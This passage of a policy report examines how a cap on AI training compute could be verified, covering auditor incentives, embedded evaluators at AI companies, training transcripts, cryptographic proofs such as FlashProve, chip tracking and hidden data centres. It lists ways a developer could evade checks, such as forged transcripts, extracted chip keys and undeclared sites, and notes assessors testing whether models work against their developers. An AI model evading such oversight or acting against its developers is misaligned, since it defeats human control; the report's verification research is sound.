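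Audit error also affects honest companies. If an audit can be off by six points either way, a company whose true share is 19% could be measured at 25% and penalized under a 20% cap. The regulator could act only on findings above 26%, but a company measured at 26% could have a true share anywhere from 20% to 32%.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

These calculations assume that auditors report what they find. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

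Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- A second team visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
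- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Independent teams also took measurements at plants in the old system, so the researchers could check the audit reports in both groups. In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which points to incentives rather than skill as the cause.

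Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator was most likely to punish those plants, so the better reports probably worked because someone was ready to act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a similar point about AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools".

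The lesson for a compute cap is that the audited company shouldn't pick its auditor or control the fee. A regulator could collect a levy from all capped companies, use it to pay auditors, and assign them to companies. Random assignment would do less than in Gujarat, because there are only a handful of companies and not many more qualified auditors, so an auditor who offends one company may have to work with it again next year. Re-checks look more promising. A second team could classify some of the same jobs without seeing the first team's answers, and the regulator could base part of the first team's pay on how well the two agreed.

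The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a second team can measure particulates again, whereas whether an experiment was safety research is partly a matter of opinion. Paying auditors for agreement might therefore teach them to make conventional judgements instead of good ones. The Gujarat experiment also introduced its changes together, so it can't show that central payment would be enough without the re-checks.

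METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free use of models from AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Companies can withhold that access, so an evaluator that depends on it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. METR still published an awkward finding about Anthropic shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. But Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the acceleration.

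### Rivals as inspectors

Competitors don't depend on the audited company's goodwill, and they have much of the expertise an audit needs. Engineers who run large training jobs at Google would probably recognise one in Anthropic's logs. Competitors also have a motive to look closely, because a company that secretly exceeds the cap may overtake those that comply, while an auditor on a fixed fee loses much less by missing a violation.

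Rivals already have some of the evidence needed to check a company's report. A developer's customer records would show whether a competitor had used that developer's public model for research, and Google has its own record of the chips it supplies to Anthropic.

A log detailed enough to audit also reveals how the company builds its models. It contains code and datasets, and a rival's inspector who has read about a better training method can't forget it. A cap would make such methods even more valuable, because a company could no longer make up for weaker ones with more computation. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets and intellectual property among the risks of pacing agreements, in addition to the antitrust limits on what competitors may share.

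Rivals may also make accusations they don't believe, because an investigation takes up the accused company's time and worries its investors even if it finds nothing. A regulator could charge the accuser the cost of investigating a groundless complaint, but a $10 million charge won't deter a rival that gains $50 million from the disruption. A much higher charge might discourage honest complaints, because a rival will rarely be certain that a company broke the cap.

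Rivals might also overlook each other's violations. If every company is slightly over the cap, none of them gains from starting an investigation that might spread to itself. Mutual checking would then produce clean reports, as Gujarat's paid auditors did.

A sensible compromise would be for rivals to supply tips and records they already hold, while a neutral auditor examines the logs. Rivals would still have a motive to look for cheating, but they couldn't read one another's code. They would have to trust an auditor whose evidence they couldn't see, so it again matters who appoints the auditor.

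### The arrangements in December 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. METR's study of Anthropic used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. Chan and Huamani quote Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work began well before Anthropic's pledge and is separate from it.

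On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe stays of four months and six weeks. Together with the terms that thezvi quotes, they give this picture:

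| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
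| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's assessors do not have the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The rule about unapproved employees would be a serious flaw in a compute audit, because someone who knows about a hidden project may not want the company to know they are talking to auditors.

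None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments, as thezvi points out. A compute cap would be one such commitment. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. A compute auditor should have the same right, because readers could then tell whether the company had kept the auditor from seeing evidence when the audit found no problems.

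The White House Accord of 29 September is broader, since Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company also signed it. It calls on each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the full text reprinted by thezvi, so each company chooses its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's safety controls work. The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing Reuters. By 31 December 2026 they must form an internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they must set minimum standards for those controls and convene an independent board committee to review compliance. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its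 commitments under the accord.

Legislators have also taken up AI audits. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would put outside evaluators inside the leading companies. State bills on audits include Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, the California bill concerned the auditors themselves. They would enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. A regulator could use such a register to assign auditors, but enrolment wouldn't give them a right to see any company's compute log.

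The accord's text doesn't mention compute, and OpenAI's four assessments are about how models behave. No audit requirement in force appears to cover how much compute a company uses or for what. METR will already see records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, so having it also check that run's chip-hours would be a small addition. Checking a cap would require checking the chip-hours of every other job in the fleet too.

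## Technical checks on what chips are doing

A company's job logs reveal how it builds its models, and access to its machines can expose customers' conversations or a model's weights (its parameters). The company might trust a hired auditor with this information, but Chinese and American developers are unlikely to show it to inspectors from the other country. Researchers have therefore tried to design checks that produce evidence of what chips did without exposing the details.

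Governments faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks, which retold the episode in August 2026 as a lesson for AI, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

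Large AI clusters are easy to see, but their use is hard to determine, and arms control has usually dealt with these two features separately. Missile silos are about as visible as clusters but have one purpose. A fermenter is as ambiguous as a cluster because it can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector may have to study the whole plant to find out which. An inspector who asks for a cluster's chip counts and network traffic may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Even a series of plain totals could show how often a lab runs big experiments. A War on the Rocks article argues that the inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring tool collected, kept and disclosed, but describes as conjecture whether AI monitoring can achieve this against a hostile state.

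Most of the designs serve what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. Outsiders check the operator's registry of chip activity, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over to commit a violation.

### Training transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should leave traces of their work for inspectors to compare with the company's account. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) The scheme relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore hand over a file's hash now without revealing its contents, and inspectors could detect any later change to the file because the hash would no longer match.

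The procedure has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy where the company can't alter it.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights that the company saves along the way.
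3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the company must supply a transcript that leads to those weights.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a similar rule, under which developers would commit all checkpoints and their training data to an independent body without revealing them.

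Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, because a big run leaves traces on many of them. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect in each period as

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-gq)}, \qquad g=\frac{H}{aTC}, \qquad q=1-e^{-fT_m}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detection the inspectors want, $H$ is the limit in FLOP, $a$ is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, and $C$ is the number of chips the company owns. The share $g$ is the smallest fraction of the fleet that could do the run. If a chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average, $q$ is the chance that it saves at least one in an inspection period of $T_m$ days.

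Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.7 million H100s. To check a company of that size against a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine about 1,300 chips a year. This figure uses Shavit's settings: a run lasting a year, monthly inspections, one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90% chance of detection. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would need to examine about 130,000. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so the lower limit would require up to 130 inspectors for this company alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for the whole world in 2021.

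The formula covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation. Shavit also knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as simulating the climate, and would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds a way. Many older chips lack the security features the scheme needs.

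### Running a sample of the work again

Inspectors still have to test whether a transcript is genuine. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so they repeat short pieces of it. They take a saved checkpoint $W_i$, train it for $k$ steps on the data that the transcript lists, and compare the result, $W'_{i+k}$, with the checkpoint that the company saved at that point:

$$\lVert W_{i+k}-W'_{i+k}\rVert_2<\varepsilon$$

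The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can't be zero, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results.

To keep the data secret from inspectors, Shavit proposes repeating the sampled steps on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The company loads the real data and checkpoints onto the cluster, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes, repeats the steps and reports whether the test succeeded. Inspectors could check inference the same way, by feeding a logged prompt to the declared model and comparing its answer with the logged one.

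The sampling arithmetic is the same as for an auditor who reads the code of sampled jobs. If 1% of a company's records are false, 300 independent random checks will find at least one false record with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. That probability is the same whether the company has 20,000 records or two million.

The result depends on several assumptions. The company must commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will draw. All records must cover the same amount of compute, or the inspectors must draw them with probability proportional to the compute they cover. Inspectors can't draw a job that was never logged. The test must also detect every false record it examines. If it detects only half, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and the inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.

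The test must also pass nearly every honest record. If numerical noise makes 1% of honest records fail, a company that has done nothing wrong has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate failures before accusing anyone.

Being able to detect the misuse of 1% of a fleet's computing work isn't enough to enforce a strict cap on single runs. In a fleet of one million H100s at 40% utilisation, 1% of two weeks' work is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would need about 1,450 checks every two weeks to have a 95% chance of catching a 10^24 FLOP run hidden in falsely labelled jobs. A company wouldn't gain anything by stretching the run over a year, because it would then face 26 rounds of checks.

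Repeating the work would take fairly little compute. If each record covers ten minutes on 1,000 chips, 1,450 checks would keep a trusted cluster of about 720 chips busy, less than 0.1% of the fleet. Storage may be a bigger burden. A checkpoint can take up terabytes, and the company would have to save one every ten minutes for each training job and keep them all until the inspectors had drawn their sample.

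The hard part is recognising a forged transcript. Jia and colleagues proposed repeating segments in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs, and later researchers found ways to fool their test. Inspectors of a compute cap have a harder job, because the company knows what the real run looked like and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Shavit doesn't solve this problem but suggests rules that could make forgery harder, such as requiring companies to start every run from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, and to commit to their data before training. The second rule fits badly with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August, because the model produces part of its training data as it goes.

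Shavit argues that even imperfect tests could deter cheating if inspectors kept them secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all of its methods. This seems plausible for a company that would lose a lot if caught. The argument is less reassuring to a rival government, which would be relying on tests that nobody has proved to work. Scher and Thiergart also call it "a tall order" for governments to agree on a cluster that both trust.

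### Limiting and recording traffic between chips

Inspectors can examine the cables between chips rather than the code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within each group would be fast, but connections to the outside would be too slow for groups to train a model together.

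As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters and that the groups exchange a two-byte number for each parameter after every training step. Each exchange would total 200 gigabytes. A group that generates 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text a second sends out less than one megabyte a second. If inspectors capped its connection at one megabyte a second, customers would notice no difference, but a single exchange between groups would take more than two days.

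The inspectors need to examine the wiring and keep monitoring it, but they learn nothing about the model. They can't tell whether a group is serving customers or the company's own researchers, so the method does little to enforce a cap on research. It also doesn't prevent training within a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days, but 10^26 would take them 62 years. For a limit as low as 10^24, the groups would have to be much smaller, closer to the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

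Researchers disagree about how long such a limit would work. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the more promising methods, but they also say that a core difficulty of verification is progress in distributed training, which lets distant chips work together. If developers learned to train with a hundredth of the communication, the two-day exchange in the example would take half an hour. Inspectors could tighten the limit, but customers would eventually notice, especially those who use images or video.

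A network tap records traffic without restricting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that captures and processes everything going into and out of a cluster, in a way that both sides can trust. Inspectors could later pick a piece of recorded output, ask which declared job produced it, and have that job repeated on a trusted cluster. This is meant to show that the cluster ran no undeclared jobs. The proposal does not address whether the declared jobs were allowed.

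A tap at the edge of a cluster doesn't record what happens inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the results of forbidden work could leave the cluster in a form that looks harmless, so it recommends collecting data on the cluster's internal activity too. That would bring back some of the exposure the tap was meant to avoid.

Sensors that measure electricity use, like the one Kimpson used, reveal less about the model. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying jobs this way would be difficult if a government was trying to cheat, and more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, says such coarse measurements could be an advantage for verification between countries because they leak fewer commercial secrets.

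### Chips that sign a record of their work

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a job and lets others verify what software is running it. Each chip holds a secret key. When a job starts, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with the key. A remote verifier can then check the signature.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how to create a record of compute use. The operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Software on the cluster checks the declaration and issues a signed certificate of what it logged. Inspectors later test the certificates on a trusted cluster or in a confidential-computing environment, so they could check each job's type and size without seeing its contents.

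Confidential computing slows chips little in normal use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one.

The signature is reliable only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign false records. The verifier also has to trust the company that designed the chip, which is awkward for an agreement between the United States and China because American companies designed most of the chips in question. Certificates also give no information about chips that don't issue them.

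Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). It puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of memory or control which other chips its chip may connect to. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one variant in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025, giving monitoring through chip hardware their lowest readiness rating. Two years after the 2024 estimate, no tested version appears to be public.

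The main dispute is whether any chip can be trusted while a hostile government has physical possession of it. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat the protections, but expects most attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find. Signed records would then reduce the number of inspections but not replace them. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that evidence from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre probably isn't sufficient on its own, and that outside measurements are harder to manipulate in some ways. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, outlined a method that needs no new hardware. Chips would have to respond to queries about the contents of their memory or prove that they had erased it, because a chip whose memory is full of other data has no room for a secret training job.

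### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it or trusting the hardware. The prover turns every step into numbers linked by equations, and the verifier checks the equations at a few random points. The encoding spreads an error in one step across most of the points, so a random check almost always exposes it.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that applies this to language models. The provider first publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which works much like a hash. It can attach a proof to a reply, and anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check that they match. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, though Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it doesn't hide the model's architecture.

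Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
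| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 18.8 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Extra work | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text. That is still a big improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which Anthropic reports took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae.

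Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that by default a proof checks one token rather than a whole reply, the one the model rates most likely to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic also tested checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed.

FlashProve also works on an altered version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change between runs. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest company that served its usual model would therefore fail a strict check. A looser setting accepts some deviations but gives weaker assurance.

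Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Solberg would have companies serve the whole-number model, so that a proof could cover a reply exactly, including any random choices between tokens. His system, Sable, can prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply. But the whole-number model picks the same token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs would also leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so the system suits open models. Song objects that companies don't serve such a model, and proposes checking random parts of the calculation they actually run, with a tolerance for rounding. At Song's default settings, nearly half of the computation could be wrong without the check detecting it.

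Other methods trade some certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that reveals only a small sample of a model's internal values. On Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in zkLLM, an older system. The method's security depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces.

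An overhead of 70 to 95 times rules out proving everything. If that ratio held for all its work, a company serving customers with 500,000 chips would need at least 35 million more for the proofs. A regulator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies came from an undeclared model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability, and at FlashProve's speed one H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The company would have to commit to its replies before the regulator drew the sample. It would also have to serve the whole-number model and keep conversations within 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most current uses.

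Even a perfect proof of a model's answer wouldn't rule out training. It shows only that certain weights, given a certain text, produce a certain result. It doesn't cover the company's other chips, or what the same chip did a minute later. A company could prove every reply it sends to customers and still be training a forbidden model in another building.

An inspector also can't subtract the chip-hours used for proven replies from the total. According to Song, a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU did the work. Song also cites research from 2026 in which a nominally large model had weights that made its calculation trivial, so the size of a model in a valid proof isn't a reliable guide to how long the chips were busy. For a compute cap, proofs of inference are mainly useful for confirming a sample of the jobs a company has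 declared as customer inference.

Proving the training itself would be more relevant. At the AViD meeting, two research groups discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used. If such proofs took 70 times as much computation as the training, a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would need more than five years of proving on the same chips. Training proofs would have to use far less computation or cover only a small sample of steps.

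### How ready the methods are in late 2026

No full-scale AI cluster appears to have had a public test of any of these methods as a check on a compute cap. Their stages of development differ a lot:

| Method | Most advanced form | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | Design on paper | No reliable test for forgeries |
| Recomputation | Prototype for inference | Needs a cluster that both sides trust, and a version for training |
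| Bandwidth limits | Detailed analysis, using mostly existing technology | Better distributed training |
| Network taps | Schematic design | Nobody has shown a working device |
| Signed records | Confidential computing on current chips | Physical attacks, and poor fit with the largest models |
| Cryptographic proofs | Working research code for inference | Cost, short texts and no coverage of training |

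The field is also small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya says about 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, and the AViD meeting in May 2026 brought together just over 100. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes recent advances in cryptography and secure hardware as promising, but says many of the approaches aren't ready for use at scale, and lists assurance of training as a direction for future research. Proving which model is running also received considerable attention at the workshop. Companies have their own reason to want such proof, since it can help protect them against tampering, but they have less commercial reason to develop a proof that they didn't train something.

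Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology with more access, such as by putting inspectors in data centres. That makes a national cap easier to verify than an international one. The United States could order its companies to admit auditors, and sampling, power meters and signed records could reduce how much those auditors must read. An agreement with China would need either inspectors both governments would admit or tools that don't exist yet.

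Better tools may not settle the argument over access, either. War on the Rocks argues that the same AI analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the two sides agreed to share it. A government has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records using software developed ten years later. It may therefore share less, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more inspections.

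## Finding chips and data centres that were never declared

Audits, repeated jobs and signed chip records cover only declared chips, so none of them will find a training run on chips that a company didn't declare. A careful cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, therefore treats a verification system as only about as strong as its weakest part. If auditors would catch 95% of violations on declared chips but investigators would find only 20% of hidden data centres, a cheater could keep the risk of detection at 20% by using a hidden data centre, even if the audits improved.

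### Building the inventory

Investigators can look for secret data centres, or they can follow chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend putting most effort into following chips. Secret sites may be hard to spot, and advances in distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. Advanced chips, however, come from very few factories.

Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would track AI chips through a chain of registrations, described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories and their customers, such as Google, would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need further permission to resell chips. The data centres that house the chips would also register. The essay compares this to how the United States regulates addictive medicines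 such as Xanax. Its guess is that chip prices would rise by a few percent.

Each sale then leaves two records, the seller's and the buyer's, and a regulator can look for chips that appear in only one. Inspectors also visit the data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can match to the declared inventory. They would need to look for every registered chip, to find out whether any have been removed, and check that every chip in the racks is registered, to find any that were never declared. Between visits, cameras can show whether anyone has moved chips out.

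Chips could also report their own location. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work explains that several servers would contact a chip and time its replies. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. This gives only a rough location, and an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

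Phones and laptops could stay off the register. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. The argument is weaker for a cap set far below the frontier, such as 10^24 FLOP.

Tracking chips from the factory works best for those made after registration begins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of chips until they are destroyed, perhaps with an exemption for small users, but notes that chips already in use would be a challenge. A regulator may have to start with totals for those chips.

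### What is left over when the totals don't match

The number of chips that a country hasn't accounted for is

$$\text{remainder} = \text{made or imported} - \text{exported} - \text{failed} - \text{declared}$$

Here is a balance for an imaginary country. The errors are invented too, since there don't seem to be published measurements of them for AI chips:

| Term | H100-equivalents | Likely error |
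|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 2,000,000 | ± 60,000 |
| Exported | 600,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Failed or scrapped | 100,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Declared stock | 1,270,000 | ± 13,000 |
| **Remainder** | **30,000** | **± 75,000** |

If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{60{,}000^2 + 30{,}000^2 + 30{,}000^2 + 13{,}000^2} \approx 75{,}000$$

The error is more than twice the remainder, so the country may be hiding nothing, or it may have 100,000 secret chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. The regulator can't tell from the balance which is true, even though it knows the largest term to within 3%.

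Even if the regulator cut the error in its production figures from 60,000 to 10,000, the total error would still be about 45,000, mostly because of exports and failures. Errors can also accumulate in the same direction, as when a country routinely overstates how many chips have failed and the resulting error grows every year.

Public data would give a less precise balance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, which leaves an uncertainty of half a million chips for one product in one year. A government with access to Nvidia's sales records could make a much more precise estimate.

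Serial numbers make undeclared chips easier to find because the regulator no longer has to subtract one large estimate from another. Instead, it has a list of the particular chips that are unaccounted for and can ask each one's last known owner where it went. The regulator should also ask to see chips that are reported broken, because otherwise owners could remove up to 100,000 working chips from this country's register by reporting that they had failed.

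### Signals from outside

Large data centres are visible from space, and their cooling equipment helps indicate their size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports on Epoch AI's attempt to map American sites this way. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half its model's estimate, so a site that seems to hold 100,000 chips might hold from 50,000 to 200,000.

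Epoch AI also expects to miss some obscure sites, particularly below 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site could still hold around 100,000 of them and perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in accuracy and completeness, and recommends checking them against satellite images as another independent source.

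Electricity use can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building, but many other buildings also use a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as hotels, supermarkets and cold stores. A hundred of these chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP, though it would take more than nine months, so power data alone is a poor way to enforce a cap that low. It is more useful for checking a site that investigators already suspect.

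A hidden site may be easiest to find before it opens. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites and supply-chain checks would probably detect its construction. Once built, it would be much harder to find, although maintenance might reveal it. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and perhaps easier to detect once running, but their construction could pass for mining or civil engineering.

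Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may show deliveries to an address that isn't on the register. Few companies have built data centres underwater, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that hiring one would give its employees a chance to report the project.

The same paper counted the people credited with building well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. The lists probably omit construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might know about a secret data centre without knowing what it was for. A covert project would presumably use fewer people.

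Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared chips and data centres without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But the agencies' evidence can be awkward to use, because a government that publishes it may expose the source.

### Ten methods and their limits

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by what each requires from other countries or from chip makers. The main limits they give are these:

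| Requirement | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Satellites and other remote sensing | Operators can conceal or camouflage buildings |
| No access | Whistleblowers | Fear of retaliation, incomplete or false information |
| No access | Energy monitoring | Unproven, and other industries use as much power |
| No access | Customs data | Misses chips that a country makes for itself |
| No access | Financial intelligence | Bank secrecy, and many purchases have innocent explanations |
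| Access | Data centre inspections | The host must agree, and may have time to hide violations |
| Access | Chip factory inspections | Need rare expertise and threaten trade secrets |
| Access | AI developer inspections | Developers can quickly change or hide software |
| Hardware rules | Chip location tracking | Covers only new chips, and skilled owners may disable it |
| Hardware rules | Automatic reporting by chips | Covers only new chips, and may raise false alarms |

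A suspicious government can use the first five methods immediately, but they give the least detail. Inspections give more if inspectors know where to go. Wasil and colleagues mention challenge inspections, which the chemical weapons treaty allows at short notice when one country suspects another of a violation. These seem particularly useful for finding hidden sites because routine inspections go to registered ones. The hardware methods would help a great deal with future chips but hardly at all with the millions already sold.

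Wasil and colleagues reviewed the methods but didn't test them. Their table gives no detection rates, so the probabilities in the next calculation are invented.

### Combining weak signals

Suppose that five signals each have a 20% chance of exposing a particular hidden site within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

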